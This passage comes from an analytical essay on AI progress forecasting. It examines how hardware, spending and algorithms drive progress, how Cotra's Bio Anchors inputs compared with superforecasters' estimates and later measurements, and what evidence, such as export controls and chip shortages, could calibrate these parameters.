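When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but when σ is close to 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates σ at 2.58 when the input is all research compute. When the input is instead the number of experiments a developer could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows what more labour would achieve with the same compute. Its middle row uses the 0.61 that Tadepalli borrows from *GATE* for a closely related quantity.

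| σ | Research effort with 10× the labour | With 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 0.61 | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models. If small experiments are enough, researchers can run many of them with a fixed stock of compute, and clever researchers can choose better ones. If not, each useful experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow. The results of Gundlach and colleagues favour the second view, at least for the most valuable innovations, because the Transformer's advantage looks modest in small runs. Whitfill and Wu caution that they had limited data on research compute and wages, so neither estimate is conclusive.

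Tadepalli's simulation is the most direct attempt to quantify the opposing view. Progress accelerates at fixed compute in 49% of its draws. At its central values, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed for progress to sustain itself. But as Tadepalli points out, the model leaves out experimental compute, so the result doesn't address the objection that experiments would become the bottleneck.

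In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues take a middle position, with σ equal to 1. They give labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithm research and compute one-third, and assume that research staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because labour grows slowly. The table applies their formula to the worked example's 5.2× growth in physical compute and adds a case in which AI systems make research labour grow tenfold every year.

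| Growth of research labour per year | Resulting growth in algorithmic efficiency | Fall in time horizon growth if compute growth halves | Hardware's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.3× | 44% | 21% |
| 10× | 7.3× | 30% | 14% |

The 14% leaves out hardware's contribution to research labour. AI systems that do research run on chips, so with a fixed budget, 1.49× as much computing per dollar pays for 1.49× as many of them. If they provide most of the labour, part of the growth in that labour also comes from hardware progress.

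## How earlier hardware forecasts turned out

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best available test case for forecasts that treat hardware as a separate variable, because several of its inputs can now be checked and other forecasters have run the same model with their own numbers. Its median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks too late, but the hardware forecast caused little of the error.

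### The four inputs of Bio Anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would require by using six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". According to Epoch AI's summary, the lowest is the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32, with a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The other four start from the speed of the brain and make different assumptions about how much training an AI system of that speed would need. Together, the six anchors give a distribution from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP for training with 2020 algorithms.

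The other three inputs are the curves for computing prices, spending and algorithms. In the 2020 version, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that year's largest training run costs $1 billion.

Cotra assumed that computing prices would halve every 2.5 years, which was a compromise. Computing per dollar had doubled every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, but it had grown faster in earlier decades, and Nvidia's new A100 chip looked much better than the V100 it replaced. Cotra had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

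In August 2022, Cotra raised the 2025 figure almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists three reasons. The A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price Cotra had used. Developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. Only the first reason concerns better chips. Cotra left the halving time at 2.5 years. The higher figure was one of several reasons Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI to 2040.

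### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Bio Anchors, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar and the institute converted the median answers into the units Bio Anchors uses.

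| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The first figure for Cotra is the 2022 revision. The others date from 2020.)

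The two hardware levels differ by a factor of 5.4. The tournament's figure is based on a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's allows for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar concludes that this explains most of the difference. If large companies pay between a third and a half of the retail price, the discount accounts for 41% to 65% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The extra year of progress in Cotra's figure accounts for another 16%, which leaves a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 unexplained.

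Bad data probably explain some of the rest. According to the team summaries in Hadshar's notes, five of the eight forecasters on one team had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's AI chips, so they predicted future prices worse than those already available.

The halving times also measure somewhat different things. Cotra expected a one-time gain of about 6× from designing AI chips that move data less and use lower-precision numbers, but the tournament's question did not cover such gains. Between 2024 and 2050, a halving time of 2.5 years yields about 17 times as much improvement as one of 4.1 years. If Cotra's rate includes the whole 6×, it accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gap on a log scale. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will eventually make computing much cheaper.

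With Cotra's 2020 inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that somebody could afford enough compute for transformative AI by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians, the chance falls to 20% and the median date moves to around 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to the growth rates for spending and computing per dollar, with spending as the largest single cause.

By a rough calculation, the superforecasters' numbers imply that the largest training run of 2050 will cost about $300 million. Cotra's spending curve is by then close to its cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, or roughly $500 billion if the US economy grows 3% a year. The two spending forecasts therefore differ by a factor of more than 1,000, while the forecasts of computing per dollar in 2050 differ by a factor of only about seven. The 46% comes from Cotra's 2020 version, which starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar,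 below the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17, so the difference in starting hardware made the gap smaller.

The 20% is not what the superforecasters believed. Their inputs give a 35% chance of sufficient compute by 2070, but their median probability of transformative AI by that year was 3.75% in a survey after the tournament. The survey defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15% in a single year, which requires more than affordable compute. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports an even larger gap with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, in which the superforecasters' inputs give 53% by 2070.

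### Comparison with later prices

Checking the hardware forecasts requires converting chip prices to FLOP per dollar. The table below assumes that a chip runs at half its peak speed, as Cotra did in 2022, and that a buyer uses it for four years. All the measured figures are in 2020 dollars because consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025.

| Forecast or measurement | FLOP per dollar |
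|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Superforecasters' median for 2024 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| H100 rented at $1.70 an hour, October 2025 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 | 3.0 × 10^18 |
| Average AI chip sold in the second quarter of 2025 | 5.9 × 10^18 |

The purchase figures overstate what a developer gets per dollar, because they leave out the server, the network, the building and the electricity. The rental figure includes those costs, but also the owner's profit. If the other costs equalled the price of the chip, the average chip would provide about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's 2022 forecast was therefore accurate to within a factor of about three on any of these measures, and probably closer for a company that buys its own chips.

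The superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about four compared with the figure for a purchased H100, the closest match to the question they answered. In 2023, Hadshar compared both forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate that already lay outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and concluded that Cotra's forecast would "necessarily prove more accurate". That conclusion was too strong, because the figure for a rented H100 falls inside the interval (3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18) and is nearer to the superforecasters' median than to Cotra's figure.

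Both forecast growth rates have been too low so far. Halving times of 2.5 and 4.1 years mean that computing per dollar grows 1.32× and 1.18× a year, respectively. Epoch AI measured 1.49× a year for 2023 to 2025, and even the low end of its interval, 1.36×, is above both forecasts. Cotra's 1.32× is almost identical to the 1.33× that Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021. Both forecasts cover several decades, so three years of faster growth don't rule out a long-run average as low as they predicted.

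Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost between $170 million and $380 million at the two H100 prices in the table. Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion was three to six times too high, although a more conservative forecast of $300 million in the same report was about right. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was five to eleven times too low, and Grok 4 roughly reached the level they expected for 2050. Cotra made the spending forecast two years before the tournament, so the superforecasters had newer information.

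### Crox's check of Davidson's model

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which extends Cotra's Bio Anchors to include research by AI systems, with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander summarised the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and applied them to Bio Anchors as well. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but both left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3×.

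Errors in growth rates compound. After five years, algorithms that improve 3× a year will have improved 65 times as much as algorithms that improve 1.3× a year. Hardware that improves at the measured rate of 1.49× a year will have improved 1.8 times as much as hardware that improves at Cotra's rate of 1.32×.

Cotra's algorithm forecast relied mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a 1.7× improvement a year. Cotra chose a slower rate of 1.3×, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for something as broad as transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3×. The other 70% comes from the paper's own rate being lower than 3×. Alexander's explanation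 for this is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while algorithms for the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

The superforecasters did better on this input. They forecast a halving time of 1.6 years, or 1.54× progress a year, mostly because they extended the same image-recognition trend without slowing it as much. However, they were asked only about that one test, and only up to 2030.

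The 3× figure is an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time for language models between six and eight months, which is a gain of roughly 3× to 4× a year. Such figures are very uncertain, and part of the gain may depend on ever-larger training runs. Even so, 1.3× is below the low end of most published ranges.

Physical compute accounts for more of the forecast error in Crox's original figures than in Alexander's summary. Alexander gives expected growth in effective compute as 3.6× a year and actual growth as 10.7×. On those numbers, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Crox gives expected growth as 2.5×, from Davidson's original model, and actual growth as about 12×, from Epoch AI's estimates. If Davidson's algorithms improve 1.3× a year, physical compute in that model grows only 1.9× a year, while Epoch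 AI's estimate was at least 4×. Algorithms then explain just over half of the error, and physical compute explains the rest. In Crox's account, nearly all of the 1.9× came from spending, and hardware improved only very slowly. Epoch AI's figures were about 2.5× a year for spending and 1.35× to 1.6× for hardware, so hardware contributed about as much to the faster growth as spending did, or more.

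Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change comes from a lower compute requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and so cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The two changes together give late 2028, and an average over several scenarios gives 2030. Because the 2.5% figure is a rough judgement, the evidence against Davidson's original compute requirement is much weaker than the evidence against his original growth rates.

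### The critics in hindsight

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will be able to afford almost any amount of it, including enough to imitate evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down.

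Cotra's inputs suggest that the criticism is right about the second half of the century but largely irrelevant to the first. In the 2020 version, computing per dollar rises by three orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2050, and spending rises by almost as much. After 2050, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which adds about 0.6 orders of magnitude by 2100, while computing per dollar can rise by another 3.4 before it reaches its ceiling. The rise in the probability of sufficient compute from 46% in 2050 to 78% in 2100 therefore depends heavily on cheaper computing, and events since 2020 cannot test that part of the forecast.

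Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost in passing, that Cotra had spent the least time on the algorithm forecast and had based it on one paper about image recognition.

Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed. Prices had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, growth in supercomputer performance had slowed, and chips were approaching physical limits. Barnett expected a halving time of three to four years or longer, which means growth of 1.19× to 1.26× a year or less, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

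So far, this forecast has been wrong. The likely reason, which a commenter pointed out at the time, is that AI developers buy specialised chips and can use lower-precision numbers, so the price of the computing they need can fall faster than the price of computing in general. Another commenter raised a longer-term problem that remains unresolved. The cost of a leading chip factory was doubling about every four years, much faster than the world economy was growing, and on that trend a single factory would cost the world's yearly output by about 2080. Either factory costs or the pace of progress would have to change well before then.

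Marius Hobbhahn also expected hardware progress to slow, with a halving time of about 2.8 years. This was the only disagreement in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that made Hobbhahn's forecast later. Hobbhahn withdrew the argument in December 2023 because it relied on 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers were using lower precision and tensor cores.

Hobbhahn's estimate of algorithmic progress was closer. He used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, a lower compute requirement and different weights for the anchors, which together moved the model's median from 2052 to 2036. That halving time is equivalent to progress of only 1.5× to 1.7× a year, so although Hobbhahn thought Cotra's rate was too slow, he still underestimated the actual rate by a lot.

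Barnett's second objection, which Hobbhahn shared, was that Cotra had used single numbers for the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. The compute requirement had a distribution covering 26 orders of magnitude, but the forecast left out uncertainty about the other inputs. Barnett thought that including it would make the forecast much wider, and that slower hardware progress would also make it later. A commenter replied that the added uncertainty would make very early dates more likely too. That point has turned out to be more useful, since Bio Anchors, according to Alexander, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

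This objection holds up best, but mainly because of algorithms. Over ten years, raising the annual growth rate for hardware from 1.32× to 1.49× increases computing per dollar by a factor of 3.4, which is small compared with 26 orders of magnitude. Raising the annual rate for algorithms from 1.3× to 3× increases effective compute by a factor of about 4,300.

A distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough, and one based on past data might not have been. When Epoch AI built the Direct Approach in 2023, it reported that investment in large training runs had grown between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022. Training spending is now estimated to grow 3.5× a year, an increase of 250%, which is above that range.

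### Finding the wrong input

In 2020, Cotra forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which implies a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The implied total was close because Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated FLOP per dollar, each by a factor of at least 2.5, and the two errors largely offset each other.

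Someone who checked only total compute would have found no problem. But the errors matter for later years, because spending and hardware have different caps. They also matter when a forecaster corrects only one input. Combining Cotra's 2022 hardware figure with the original $1 billion gives 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. In 2022 Cotra also lowered the odds of a $1 billion run, which reduces this problem.

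A forecast that did not predict prices or budgets did about as well on total training compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extended the growth of training compute directly, starting from a doubling time of six months. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Doubling that every six months gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out. That is less than half the compute used to train Grok 4, but a good forecast for three years ahead. Epoch AI did not expect such projections to be reliable over decades, partly because Moore's law might break down.

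Separate inputs made Bio Anchors easier to correct. The tournament's organisers could replace three of its inputs and keep the compute requirement, and Hobbhahn could change the rate of algorithmic progress without building a new model. Alexander could trace the late date largely to one input because Cotra had given that input as a number. If she had published only the date, the forecast would have been just as wrong, but nobody could have traced the error to a particular input.

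Separating the inputs did not improve the estimates. Cotra had spent most of the research time on the compute requirement and openly said that the algorithm forecast got the least. Readers could see from the report that one of its most influential inputs was among the least researched, and a few pointed this out, but the model's median stayed near 2050 until Cotra revised it two years later.

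## What evidence would calibrate the parameters

Cotra's forecast of total training compute was nearly right because an error in spending offset an error in hardware. Errors can cancel in the same way when a forecaster uses past progress to estimate how much each input matters. Hardware, spending and algorithms have all grown roughly exponentially, so a model that gives one of them too much weight and another too little can still fit the record. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single out one set of parameters.

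### Four models with the same past

Suppose that growth in capability is a weighted sum of the growth rates of the three inputs, in orders of magnitude a year:

**growth in capability = 0.17 × w_h + 0.54 × w_s + 0.48 × w_a**

The identity for effective compute sets the weights for hardware (w_h), spending (w_s) and algorithms (w_a) to 1 each, which gives total growth of 1.19 orders of magnitude, or 15.6×, a year. Many other combinations of weights give the same total.

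| What drives capability | Weights (hardware, spending, algorithms) | Past growth per year | If spending stops | If hardware stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1, 1, 1 | 15.6× | 4.5× | 10.5× |
| Physical compute only | 1.67, 1.67, 0 | 15.6× | 1.9× | 8.1× |
| Algorithms only | 0, 0, 2.5 | 15.6× | 15.6× | 15.6× |
| Hardware only | 6.9, 0, 0 | 15.6× | 15.6× | 1× |

Common sense rules out the last row. An operation does the same work whether it came from a cheaper chip or a bigger budget, so hardware and spending should have equal weights, at least in training. More years of the same trends won't show how much weight compute should have relative to algorithms. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a period when one input departs from its trend while the others stay on theirs.

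Hardware progress has deviated from its trend, but by too little to calibrate its effect on time horizons. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Compared with steady annual growth of 49%, these are deviations of about 0.1 orders of magnitude, the first below the trend and the second above it. With the elasticity of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, a deviation of that size changes time horizons by about 11%, which is too small to detect in a trend that doubles every few months.

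Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement left over after they account for compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this remainder comes from better training data, and that forecasters should model data as a separate term.

In their study of 231 language models, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs are hard to separate because developers introduced both at the same time. They compared about 90 versions of their statistical model. In their preferred version, innovations help equally at any scale, while in some others, innovations change how steeply performance improves with scale. These alternatives predicted held-out data almost as well (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91) but have very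 different implications if compute stops growing.

Developers' choices also bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. If companies with good methods also use the most data, a statistical model will attribute part of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If they instead save money by using less data, the model will overestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of the methods is 0.5, and at 93% when it is −0.5.

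The bias could be large. In controlled experiments, the exponent relating prediction error to the amount of data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate could be nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Correcting for this would reduce it from 2.8× a year to about 1.12×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in exponents to the size of the models in their data. To address the bias, Whitfill proposes running experiments or using an event that changes how much compute developers have without changing the quality of their algorithms.

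### Experiments and comparisons between models

Researchers can avoid the selection bias by comparing models of several sizes within one family, or by rerunning old algorithms alongside new ones, but the reruns have used very little compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained its LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated as far as 10^23 FLOP.

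Larger reruns would be cheap by industry standards. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable model in 2023, costs about $12,000 on H100s rented at $1.70 an hour and running at half their peak speed. The full cost might be a hundred times higher, because LSTMs use GPUs less efficiently than Transformers and researchers would need many runs to find good settings. That would be about a million dollars, and it would replace most of the extrapolation with measurements.

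The scale of experiments matters because small tests can miss the most important innovations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and a set of small experiments, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms (A) raise capability only while training compute (T) is larger than A. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become.

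The same paper raises a difficulty that bigger reruns wouldn't solve. Growing compute may have led researchers to invent algorithms that favour large runs. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might have worked on getting more from small runs, as some academic groups do now. An experiment can test only existing algorithms, so it can't show what researchers would have invented with less compute.

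Comparisons between released models are easy to make, but they can give implausible results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That implies a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to about 240 million times a year. A more careful method is to fit a line through the models that reached each score with the least compute, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16× to 60× a year this way. But many of the most compute-efficient models may have learned from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied while using 3% of the compute. The estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress.

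Mertens and colleagues reduce the selection problem by comparing models from the same developer and period. This removes any advantage a company has across all its models, although a company can still save its best methods for its largest runs. They estimate that Microsoft was 60.5 times as compute-efficient as small developers, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, trained largely on text written by other AI systems, so its lead is probably another case of uncounted compute.

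Epoch AI's article puts overall progress in algorithms and data at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate is higher than the 3× in the worked example because it is meant to include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Developers publish very little about how much compute these stages use, so the estimate rests largely on judgement.

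### How *The Price of Progress* splits falling prices

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, starts from what customers pay to run finished models rather than from training compute. The researchers used archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website to collect the lowest price for each model's tokens between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running a whole test. The token counts matter because reasoning models can have a lower price per token and still cost more to run, since they generate so many tokens.

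They then fitted a simple equation:

**log(cost of the test) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × time**

The score enters as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The number b₂ shows how fast the cost falls for a fixed score. The main analysis leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a sensible customer wouldn't choose it.

The researchers used open-weight models to separate the effect of competition on prices from the effect of technology. Developers of these models publish the trained weights, so any company can run them, and competition among those companies should keep prices close to the cost of the computing. A fall in open-weight prices should therefore come from better hardware and algorithms. If closed-model prices fall faster, the difference should come from shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight trend by the improvement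 in hardware leaves the part due to better algorithms.

| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost, all models | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) |
| Yearly fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
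| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| Hardware's share of the fall, in logarithms | 21% | 15% |

(Ranges are 90% intervals. The study itself estimates competition by comparing closed with open-weight models, so the third row is approximate.)

A third test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, had only 13 usable data points. Costs fell by an estimated 4.7× a year, but the interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so they may not have fallen at all.

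The hardware figure comes from Rahman's 30% a year. The researchers treat it as a 30% fall in the price of a fixed amount of performance, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.43×. Treating it as a 30% rise in performance per dollar gives 1.3×, and Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49×. The choice makes little difference, since the estimate for algorithms stays between 3.1× and 3.6×. However, memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model runs, and bandwidth per dollar has grown only 8% a year. If that were the right measure of hardware progress, the estimate for algorithms would rise to about 4.3×.

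The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the cost of the science test falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Hardware alone should have cut it faster, which would imply that algorithms got worse. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because many models aim at other goals, such as quick answers. The rate also depends on the score. Costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores on the science test and 1.7 for the lowest, so there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress.

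For a forecaster, the study's greatest weakness is that it counts better data and learning from larger models as "algorithms". A small model can be cheap to run because a great deal of compute went into training the larger model it learned from. Part of the 3× could therefore come from the hardware and spending used to train those larger models. The study also measures the efficiency of running AI systems, which may improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

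### Developers cut off from the best chips

US export controls look like the event Whitfill asks for, because they raised the price of compute for Chinese developers for reasons outside those developers' control. The compute gap between US and Chinese developers is large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

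Under the worked example's assumptions, Chinese developers with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be roughly ten months behind, the time it takes to gain one order of magnitude of effective compute at 1.19 orders of magnitude a year. If they had to discover their own algorithms, and algorithmic progress followed compute, they would be about 17 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This could mean that compute matters less than the worked example assumes and that algorithms don't depend on having one's own compute, but there are at least four other explanations.

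Copying is the most important complication in estimating the effect of missing chips from the gap between American and Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, although analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, don't consider it the only explanation for the narrowing gap. A developer who copies benefits from American compute, so the gap understates how far the missing chips would otherwise have set that developer back.

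Some compute has also gotten past the controls. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways around them. Chinese developers may therefore have had more compute than their official purchases suggest.

Money is a third difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists both limited capital and the export controls as constraints on Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They would have bought fewer chips than their US rivals even without the controls, so this comparison can't separate the effect of hardware from the effect of spending.

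Finally, the controls may have changed the algorithms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a shift towards compute-efficient models and software. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made to comply with the controls. If scarcity led to better algorithms, the controls changed both compute and algorithms, and Whitfill's condition fails. But a forecaster who wants to know how developers react to less compute would want to include this effect.

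tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second includes copying, smuggled compute and training environments bought from American suppliers. Putting numbers on the two parts would make the export controls much more informative, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each of them copies.

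The Chinese developer Moonshot may soon provide a sharper test. It usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Comparing the company before and after a sudden loss of access would remove the effect of lasting differences in talent and wealth. The comparison would work best if American companies did not block the copying of their models at the same time, but the article's title suggests that both are happening at once.

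### Chip and memory shortages

A shortage changes how much computing a dollar buys for everybody, and no single developer chooses it. For example, the rise in H100 rental prices between October 2025 and March 2026 cut the computing a dollar could rent by 28%, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. If that had applied to all of a developer's compute, its models' time horizon would have been 14% shorter if algorithmic progress was unaffected and 22% shorter if it slowed along with compute. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, this is a delay of only three to six weeks, which ordinary variation in release dates would hide.

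Another problem is that rental prices rose because of a surge in demand for AI, which was partly due to improvements in AI. A naive analysis might therefore conclude that expensive chips make AI better. A chip shortage caused by a fire, an earthquake or a trade ban would be more useful evidence, because AI progress doesn't cause those events (or causes them only indirectly).

Researchers could also compare developers who rent chips by the month with developers who own them, since higher rents hurt only the first group. The two groups differ in other ways, and the largest companies have long contracts, but the comparison would at least control for factors that affect the whole industry.

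A memory shortage could cause a much larger shock in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Developers who depend on Huawei would then fall further behind for a reason unrelated to their own algorithms or budgets. To learn from this, a forecaster would need to know how much of those developers' training actually runs on Huawei chips.

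### Asking researchers

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included questions about how much less progress in AI there would have been over the past decade with less of one input. It invited about 4,271 machine learning researchers, of whom 738 responded, and gave each a random selection of questions.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
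| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

Hardware comes first, which seems to contradict its small share of growth in the worked example. After a decade, the imagined change would leave developers with a quarter of the computing per dollar they would otherwise have had. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so they would be one year behind, a loss of about 10% of the decade's growth on a logarithmic scale.

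The 60% makes more sense if progress is measured by the length of the tasks that AI can do. If this length doubles every seven months, being one year behind makes the tasks 70% shorter. AI Impacts did not define a unit of progress, so respondents with the same belief about hardware could answer 10% or 70%. This alone makes the survey nearly useless for setting a parameter.

The answers can still be compared with each other. Researchers put the loss at 60% for a factor of four in hardware, or about 30% for each factor of two, and at 35% for a factor of two in funding. They therefore seem to treat cheaper chips and bigger budgets as roughly interchangeable, as the identity for effective compute does. Their answer on algorithms fits that identity less well. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, so half as much progress on a logarithmic scale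 would have meant losing a factor of about 150. Yet the median loss was smaller than for a factor of four in hardware. Either the researchers undervalued algorithms or the 22,000-fold estimate is too high, and the selection problem makes the second quite possible.

### Which data would be worth most

Epoch AI's 90% interval for hardware growth, 1.36× to 1.66× a year, is about 0.09 orders of magnitude wide. Ho and colleagues' interval for algorithms, in which compute needs halve every 2 to 22 months, is 19 times as wide, at about 1.6 orders of magnitude. If the two errors are independent, knowing hardware growth exactly would narrow the range for next year's effective compute by about 0.1%, while halving the interval for algorithms would narrow it by almost half.

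This comparison exaggerates the value of data on algorithms, because a model that assumes faster algorithmic progress must also assume a smaller effect of compute on capability to fit past data. The two assumptions offset each other while the trends continue, so the forecasts differ only when an input leaves its trend, and then by less than one would expect from the raw intervals. The table shows the doubling time of time horizons if spending stopped growing.

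| What is uncertain | Range | Doubling time after spending stops |
|---|---|---|
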